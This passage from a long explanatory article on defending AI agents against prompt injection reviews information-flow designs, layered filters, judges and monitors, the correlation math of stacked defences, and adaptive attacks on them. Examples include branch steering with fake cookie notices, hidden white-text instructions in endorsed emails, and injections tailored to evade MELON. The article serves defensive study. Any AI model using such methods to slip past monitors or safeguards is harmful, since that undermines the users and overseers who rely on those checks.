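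Unlike with CaMeL, untrusted text can influence which calls the agent makes under ROPE, so ROPE's guarantee is narrower in that respect. An injection might also lead the agent to choose the wrong value from an accepted source, such as a different supplier's account in the payment log. An attacker who has broken into Alice's mailbox would also pass the authentication check.

### Counting the questions to the user

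When a call is blocked, the system can ask the user for permission instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this makes the usual comparisons unfair. Researchers typically compare a defended agent that cannot ask the user anything with an undefended agent that takes every action without asking. But real products such as GitHub Copilot already ask before taking actions with serious consequences. On this view, labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent needs to ask only about calls that the rules cannot clear.

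Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure autonomy. Let v be the number of calls in a run that break the policy and so need a person's approval. They add up v over all the tasks that the agent completes, which gives the total load on the user. They also calculate the task completion rate with at most k questions per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anything, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with no limit on how often it can ask.

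The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES. FIDES's planner has no information about the rules, so it may break them unnecessarily. For example, it might read an untrusted variable it did not need and lose the right to make a payment. Prudentia's planner receives the rules and the current labels, and must explain why it needs to read a variable before it does so.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving individual calls. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a call that the rules would block without approval. If the agent reads the list as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email, Prudentia relabels it as trusted, and the agent can complete all ten items after one question.

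With GPT-5 as the model, the agents achieved the following results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

| Agent | TCR@∞ | Total questions | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Adding labels to the ordinary agent reduced its questions by about a fifth without affecting the tasks it completed. Prudentia asked less than a fifth as many questions as FIDES and completed more tasks. Prudentia's advantage depends on the model, however, because planning around a set of rules seems to require a capable one. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia asked about three times as many questions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% compared with 50.3%).

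On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking the user any questions. On the simulated Reddit site, 36–61% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model. These tasks were easy for a design of this kind because each required only a comment or an upvote and none depended on what other users had written.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Prudentia also cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as the ordinary agent with labels, averaging 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task depending on the type of work. The extra cost is probably worthwhile if it saves a user several interruptions.

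Wrong answers from the user are a more serious concern. Kolluri and colleagues counted questions on harmless tasks, where the right answer is always yes, and assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. Endorsement makes each answer more important. If the email with the to-do list also contains an instruction in white text, a clerk who reads the visible list and endorses the email also makes the hidden instruction trusted, and the agent can then act on it without asking again. Approving ten calls one at a time would be tedious, but the clerk might notice a strange recipient.

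Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these questions to future work. At a minimum, the clerk should see the text exactly as the model will receive it, including any hidden characters, together with its source. For long or complicated documents, it may be safer to accept more questions about individual calls.

### Agents that use a screen

Agents that work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard are hard to plan for, because each step normally depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) nevertheless adapts CaMeL to them. The privileged model never receives a screenshot, so the program it writes must cover in advance every situation that might arise, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each step, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, checks the description against the expected state,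 and only then clicks or types.

These programs are much longer than those for ordinary tools. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

The design was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected version solved 28% with one attempt. It solved 57% in at least one of five attempts, but achieving that rate in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

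The program prevents an attacker from adding actions, but it gives less protection than with ordinary tools. A policy can check the recipient in a call to send an email, but a click specifies only a position on the screen. The same click might close a notice or open a hostile website. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their agent without data-flow rules, and show how an attacker can exploit this.

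In an attack called branch steering, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The agent's program includes a step that finds and dismisses cookie notices, so the vision model returns the position of the fake one and the agent clicks on it. The click takes the agent to the attacker's website, even though every action it performed was part of the original program.

The researchers tried two extra checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the web page's code. It caught the fake notice in simple banners but missed it in more elaborate ones, where the attacker could write code that also described a cookie notice. The other had independent models confirm each click, but it was hard to get them to reject fake notices without also rejecting real ones. An attacker who subtly altered the pixels of an advertisement got past both checks.

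## Working out what several layers are worth together

Foerster and colleagues gave their screen-controlling agent two different checks, and an attacker got past both with one altered advertisement. People who stack layers expect this to be rare, usually because of a simple multiplication. If an input filter misses 10% of attacks, and a judge model misses 10% of those the filter lets through, only 1% get past both. A third layer of the same quality would leave 0.1%. For layers with miss rates p₁ to pₙ:

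share of attacks that pass every layer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that has passed the filter is no more likely than any other to pass the judge. A layer also lowers the combined rate only if it can stop the attack. Suppose an accounts assistant has a filter, a judge and a rule against emailing outsiders. If an attacker hides text in an invoice only to get a false bank account into the summary, the email rule misses every such attack, so its miss rate is 1 and it adds nothing. A designer therefore has to do the calculation separately for each harm.

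### What correlation does to the product

For two layers that examine the same input, the exact share of attacks that pass both is:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If both layers miss 10% of attacks, P is 1% when ρ is 0, 3.7% when it is 0.3 and 5.5% when it is 0.5. When ρ is 1, P is 10%, so the second layer stops no additional attacks.

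Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives bounds for any number of layers. The share that passes all of them can never exceed the miss rate of the best one. A tighter bound covers layers that fail independently except when some common cause, with probability γ, disables them all:

P ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁p₂…pₙ

Suppose 2% of hostile invoices arrive as scans that none of the company's filters can read. Three filters that each independently miss 10% of the readable ones would let through 2.1% of all hostile invoices, and ten such filters would still let through 2%. To do better, the company needs a filter that reads images, or a rule that doesn't depend on reading the invoice.

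Layers can also miss the same attacks without sharing a defect, because some attacks are harder to recognise. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 60% of hard ones. Each then misses 10.5% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6², or 3.8% of attacks. Multiplying the overall miss rates would underestimate this as 1.1%.

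### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough for layering to provide real assurance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for layers that check proposed actions. The test used 1,119 labelled examples, of which 560 should be blocked, 180 deserve a warning and 379 are harmless. The dangerous ones include commands that destroy data or expose passwords.

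One layer was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four used GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus as judges. Every layer could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". A "review" result passes the decision to a person, and the table counts it as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
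|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% (49 of 560) | 1.21 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% (10 of 560) | 2.13 |

Haiku and Opus jointly missed nearly five times as many actions as they would have if their errors were independent. The rules were less accurate than either judge, but the rules and Opus jointly missed about as few actions as multiplying their miss rates would predict.

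The last column is Yang's measure. It gives the number of independent layers, all with the pair's typical miss rate, that would produce the measured result:

n = ln P / ln g, where g = √(p₁p₂)

For Haiku and Opus, P is 0.052 and g is 0.105, so n = (−2.96)/(−2.25) ≈ 1.3. For the rules and Opus, P is 0.0125 and g is 0.119, so n = (−4.38)/(−2.13) ≈ 2.1. Two independent layers have an n of 2. If two layers have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same actions, n is 1. The minimum is somewhat higher if their miss rates differ. An n above 2 means that the layers miss the same actions less often than chance would predict.

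All six pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and the four pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. The four judges together were worth about 1.8 layers, but that estimate is based on only five joint misses. Using a judge from another company made little difference. When Yang added one from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.31 and 1.43.

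Other model panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a different measure on a general evaluation task and estimates that a panel of nine models is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### How far Yang's result reaches

Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful command that matches none of them, and then only has to word it so that it also gets past the judge. A score of 2 on a fixed collection of actions doesn't measure how hard that would be.

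Yang also did not establish that the rules and judges are independent. The data showed no clear correlation, but they were too sparse to exclude one. The odds ratio is 1 for independent layers, and its 90% confidence interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang had set limits in advance for how close to independence the results had to be. No pair met the main limit. Every pairing of the rules with a judge met a looser one, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together, so meeting that limit does not show independence.

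The rules did much worse outside the area they were written for. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the three collections, but their developers had tuned them on one and patched them after testing on the other. In the third, which covers subjects such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two layers' misses are independent. All three collections came from the project that built the rules. On dangerous commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and when rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

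Five conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges appeared to catch 21 more actions, but eight of these were requests for review, which help only if a person is available. The contrast between the two kinds of pair held under both counts. With "review" counted as a miss, Haiku and Opus still scored 1.32 and the rules with Opus scored 2.09.

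### Why accuracy alone does not predict a layer's value

What a new layer adds depends on how many of the attacks missed by the existing layers it catches. Suppose a judge misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the company is choosing between two filters to add. Filter A misses 50 of the 1,000, but the judge misses all of those too, so 50 attacks get past both. Filter B misses 600, twelve times as many, but it catches 70 of the 100 that the judge misses, so 30 get past both. The company should buy filter B, provided its false alarms are tolerable.

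Yang found a real case of this by adding layers to each of the four possible sets of three judges. The table gives the total number of extra dangerous actions caught across the four sets, counting "review" as a miss.

| Added layer | Missed on its own | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules plus a set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
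| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules improved the rule layer's accuracy by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges already caught the relevant actions. The list of 50 patterns was very inaccurate but still caught a few actions that three judges had missed. Counting "review" as a catch made the rules' advantage much smaller, with the 174 rules adding 31 actions and a fourth judge adding 21. A company comparing products should run its existing layers on a set of attacks, then test each product on the attacks that get through.

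### Seven safeguards and an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a stack of jailbreak defences under attack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023:

- a filter for improbable text
- a detector of unusual tokens
- a guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes of the model's activations, at different depths
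- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote

The main attack surrounded each of 100 harmful requests with combinations of stock sentences, then kept the most promising versions and recombined them over 30 generations. The researchers ran it separately against each safeguard, using knowledge of how that safeguard worked, and repeated everything three times.

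For each pair of safeguards, the researchers calculated the correlation between the requests that got past one and those that got past the other. It ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs that excluded the guard model. They also ran the attack repeatedly with no safeguards, and the correlation between two such runs averaged 0.620. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the association between safeguards. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment did not show that they failed together because they work in similar ways.

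A real stack applies every safeguard to the same prompt, so the researchers also attacked whole stacks. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when each safeguard was attacked separately with its own prompt.

| Stack | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Rate against its strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
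| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time. The six weaker safeguards together therefore helped somewhat, but less than the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, which made the stack hard to assess. The correlation between failures can be estimated only if there are enough failures, so the method is most informative for weak defences, although buyers most need it for strong ones. The guard model let through about three requests in 100, and its correlations with the other safeguards ranged from 0.014 to 0.110. These low values do not show that the layers are diverse, because a layer that almost never fails has little opportunity to fail alongside another. On Llama-2, a model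 that refuses more readily, none of 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, so there were no failures to correlate.

The guard model's low failure rate was also specific to the attack. When the researchers used another language model to rewrite the requests, attacks on the guard model succeeded 19% of the time instead of 3%, even though this method tried only about one-thirtieth as many candidates. A designer who had multiplied by 3% to estimate the layers' combined failure rate would therefore have used a figure about six times too low for the rewriting attack. These experiments used small, old models and single-message jailbreaks, so the percentages don't apply to current agents.

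### An estimate built on assumed correlation

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots. For an attacker who escalates gradually over many messages, Patil assumes miss rates of 30% for a filter that analyses meaning, 15% for a conversation tracker, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. Multiplying these rates gives the attack a success rate of 0.045%.

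Patil recognises that the first three layers all depend on understanding language and may fail together, and adjusts the estimate with a correlation factor ρ:

P = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (highest miss rate)^ρ

This formula is a rule of thumb, and ρ is a guess. For a pessimistic ρ of 0.7, Patil reports an attack success rate of 8.2%, but the formula gives 4.3%. The reported figure is also impossible under the paper's own assumption that human reviewers miss only 5% of attacks, because then no more than 5% can pass all four layers, whatever the correlation.

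A simulation of the four automatic detection layers caught all 40 gradually escalating attacks, which is encouraging, but 40 attacks are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.045%. The layers detected 72.9% of all 716 simulated attacks. On 416 harmful single-message requests from a public benchmark, the filter that analyses meaning caught 70.9% by itself and all the layers together caught 71.2%, so the other layers added very little. Patil says that measuring the correlation is the critical next step.

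### False alarms and broken tasks

When any layer can block a request, adding layers also adds false alarms. Three filters that each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate requests will together block 2.97% of them (1 − 0.99³) if their errors are independent. An agent that makes ten model calls per task, with all three filters on each call, would have at least one false alarm in 26% of its tasks (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the three filters always flag the same legitimate requests, the total stays at 1%. Layers that work differently are better at catching what the others miss, but their false alarms also overlap less, so together they tend to block more legitimate requests.

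Testing safeguards separately can also underestimate how often the full stack refuses harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards individually refused between 8 and 39 of 100 harmless prompts, and 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were designed to provoke refusals. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they produced refusals that neither caused by itself.

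*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in agents. It tested 13 defences against indirect injection in 65 combinations, from single defences to stacks of four, on tasks from AgentDojo. An undefended agent completed 80% of the tasks when not under attack. One stack of four combined Spotlighting, two tools that remove suspicious text from results, and a checker for proposed tool calls. No attack in the standard test succeeded against this stack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. A lighter combination, which put markers around outside text and filtered out unneeded tools, let through 0.4% of attacks, and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks.

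The researchers attributed 30 of the larger stack's 38 failures on ordinary tasks to interactions between the defences. A cleaning tool can remove the evidence that the action checker needs to approve a legitimate call. Markers that one defence inserts can corrupt a file's identifier or trigger unnecessary cleaning by another. Repairing these conflicts let no attacks through and raised the completion rate from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

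Another way to limit false alarms is to require a second signal before blocking. Patil estimated that CivicShield's layers would together flag 7.8% of legitimate conversations, but the rate in simulation was 13.8%. Requiring a second signal reduced the share of legitimate conversations blocked to 2.9%, but the system then blocked only 29.3% of attacks immediately. It flagged another 43.6% for closer monitoring, which depends on layers that the simulation did not include.

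### Delay and the order of the checks

The number of layers is a poor guide to how much delay they add. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent took 15 seconds on an average harmless task. With markers and the tool filter, it took 23 seconds but used 40% fewer tokens. With the action checker and one of the cleaning tools, it took 935 seconds. The stack of four took only 11 seconds, probably because most tasks broke off early. A low average delay can therefore mean that a defence is stopping the agent from working.

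Running a fast filter before a slower judge can save time. The filter can block whatever it flags and send everything else to the judge, or it can send only what it flags to the judge and let everything else through. The table compares these two arrangements using the earlier example of a million requests that include 1,000 attacks. The filter misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the judge misses 10% and wrongly flags 2%, and their errors are independent.

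| Arrangement | Requests the judge examines | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and judge can each block | 989,060 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Judge examines only what the filter flags | 10,940 | 14.5% | 0.02% |

If the lightweight filter blocks the requests it flags and the judge checks the rest, the judge's work falls by only about 1%, because attacks are rare. Sending the judge only the flagged requests cuts its work by 99%, but the miss rates no longer multiply. More attacks get through than with either check alone, since an attack needs to get past only one of them. A company that wants this saving should make the filter sensitive enough to miss hardly any attacks and have the judge clear the false alarms, as in Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions.

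*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) chooses detectors separately for each input, because they make different mistakes. No detector was best in all of its tests. Some missed attacks in long structured documents, while another raised many false alarms on harmless text. Choosing among detectors can avoid running them all, but an attacker who could influence the choice might steer a hostile document to a detector that is likely to miss it.

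### Average attacks and the worst attack

Adding a filter can greatly reduce the average success rate of attacks without making the best available attack any harder. Suppose a company tests its assistant with three kinds of injection before and after adding a filter for suspicious wording.

| Injection | Share of the test set | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known phrases | 60% | 20% | 1% |
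| Text disguised with unusual characters | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| A polite request in ordinary business language | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| **Average over the test set** | | **25%** | **5.2%** |

The average falls by almost four-fifths, which is a real improvement if most attackers reuse old injections. But an attacker who can choose will send the polite request, which succeeds as often as before. If attackers can try repeatedly, even a low success rate per attempt may be enough.

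Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text is an extreme example. It blocked every prompt that contained a standard string of nonsense characters, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that the adaptive attack generated. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against a stack of four defences and 0.4% of the time against a stack of two. When the attacker knew the defences and targeted each complete stack, both rates rose to 8.0%. The larger stack also made the agent almost useless.

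Combining different kinds of layers helps against an attacker who has adapted to only one of them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a set of 34 detectors caught all 20 injections written to evade one detector. With the classifier that analyses meaning switched off, the simpler detectors still caught 14 of the 20. But the full set caught only 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in long business documents, and none of these attacks was written to evade the whole set.

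The benefit of a stack can also depend on the model behind it. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate simulated control rooms. The full set of guardrails reduced attack success by 11 to 17 percentage points for agents using GPT-5.4-mini, but in one of the same settings raised it by 9.8 points for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. A possible reason for the lack of protection is that the guardrails check for structured output, such as formal requests for action, and Haiku more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose.

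A new layer lowers the worst case only if it stops the attack that currently works best. The rule about recipients stops that attack, the polite request to forward customer records, provided it covers every route out of the company. If the company also adds a detector, as Aljumaily and colleagues did with their strictest monitor, it should judge the detector by how often a capable attacker can get a false account number past it, because the rule does not cover that attack.

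## Testing the defence and judging a claim of security

To measure how often a capable attacker can get past a detector, a company needs someone to play that attacker. Many published tests instead replay a fixed list of known attacks. This is cheap and tests every product the same way, but it usually makes a defence look stronger than it is.

### Why fixed attack lists overstate security

One reason is that a detector's developers may have trained it on the list, as happened with PIGuard and BIPIA. Another is that the attacks on the list were written for some other system. For *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had fooled, but in only 12% against two other models. A company that tests its assistant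 with borrowed attacks may therefore record a low success rate only because those attacks were written for a different system.

Lists of attacks also tend to lack variety. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft challenge in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. The researchers later replayed attacks from the challenge against models not used in it. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with under 5% in earlier benchmarks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% on other agent benchmarks. Nobody had written the attacks for either model, so even these rates may understate how often a targeted attack would succeed.

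### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and respond to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025 that is also on the USENIX Security 2026 programme, tested 12 published defences in this way. Their attacks all followed the same loop: propose some texts, score them against the defended system, keep the best and use those to propose better ones. They used four versions of this loop:

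- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording would help. They require full access to the model, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks, with a higher reward the closer an attack comes to succeeding.
- Search asks a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while a second model rates their progress from 1 to 10.
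- Human attackers write and revise their own texts. More than 500 people joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the developers of most of them had reported success rates near zero. The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo's agent tasks. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

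| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| ProtectAI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
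| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search showed that Spotlighting helped this model considerably and that PromptGuard did not help it.

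These attacks did not need enormous computing power. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. However, the attackers had a lot of feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, which a well-designed application would hide.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs each task twice, the second time with a harmless summarising request in place of the user's, and treats the same tool call in both runs as a sign of injection. Against one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Given the details, it produced injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

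Human attackers together broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other designs that choose their actions before reading outside text, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore not evidence against those designs. A fair test of them would use tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads.

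### What persistence adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. To keep that chance below 10% over 1,000 attempts, the defender would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

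Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the rate would be about 31% after ten attempts and could never exceed 50%.

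Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can learn from earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues had language models attack three other models in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an assistant to reveal a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time. In the first round, the success rate was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising.

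Those figures could arise even if the attackers learned nothing. Each defender faced 315 attacks, and a constant success rate of 0.6% per round could easily produce no successes in the first round and about 9% in total after 15. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence of learning. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that remembered their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers without that memory.

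A low success rate per attempt can also hide a high success rate per attacker. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, fewer than 1% of submissions achieved their goal. Yet in a scenario where teams had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat GPT-4o-mini protected by a text classifier, while 32% beat a judge model and 17% beat all the defences together. Across all scenarios, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating the judge.

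A defender can stop attempts from accumulating by cutting off attackers whose attempts fail. If each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the campaign, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is:

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding (p) and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker blocked (d), an attacker who keeps trying has about a 21% chance of succeeding before being blocked. If a more robust model reduces p to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 2.5%. Blocking gives no benefit if the attacker can return under a new email address and the company does not connect the attempts.

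### How well current models resist

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports on its abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat summarised Anthropic's injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 and later compared several Claude models as browser agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results from August 2026.

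Outside the developers' own reports, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored the competition. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply.

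| Model | Application | Attempts | Attack success rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen | 1 | 17.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 1 | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | Anthropic |
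| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by the user | 1 | about 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection through tools | 1 | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool-using, coding and screen agents | 1 | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tool-using, coding and screen agents | 1 | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Text-only tasks | 15 | 9.5% | Jain and colleagues |

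The testers used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It shows that the application can matter as much as the model. The same model resisted every attack in one coding environment, but when it operated a screen, attacks usually succeeded eventually. Across the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on tool-using agents, 3.1% on screen agents and 2.5% on coding agents.

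Averages also hide opposite weaknesses. In larger follow-up tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a secret from its session in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When attackers forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Opus in none. An accounts department worried about forged authority might therefore choose a different model from one worried about leaked passwords.

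Newer models generally resist injections better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested, so resistance to injections does not imply resistance to misuse. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that claim does not establish how often injections succeed against it.

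### Should designers rely on robust models?

This progress is the first argument for relying more on robust models and layered monitoring. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. Robust models and monitoring also address harms that rules cannot exclude, such as a false account number in a summary, and they let an agent choose its next action after reading outside text.

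LLMail-Inject provides some evidence that layers make an attacker's task harder. Of the submissions that the detectors caught, about 19% had triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped detection. Disguising an instruction well enough to fool the detector may also make the assistant less likely to follow it. In the second phase, after Microsoft had strengthened its defences, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. However, Microsoft had changed many things at once, so the result does not show which change helped. Participants also could not read the model's output, so the result does not show how well the defences would work against better-informed attackers.

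David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes, however, that developers may never totally mitigate prompt injection, so security teams should treat it as a lasting risk that no product or appliance can remove. David C also warns against repeating the history of SQL injection, in which companies first built databases into their websites, then learned to protect them through about a decade of breaches.

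In Gray Swan's competition, one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs to be combined with designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from their control flow.

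Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on the harm a successful attack would cause. Suppose a company receives 20 hostile emails a day, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success. It should expect a success about every ten days, and has a 95% chance of at least one in a month. That may be acceptable if the result is a misleading summary that a clerk is likely to catch, but not if it is the theft of the customer database. The company should therefore prevent the theft with a deterministic rule and rely on the robust model for the remaining harms.

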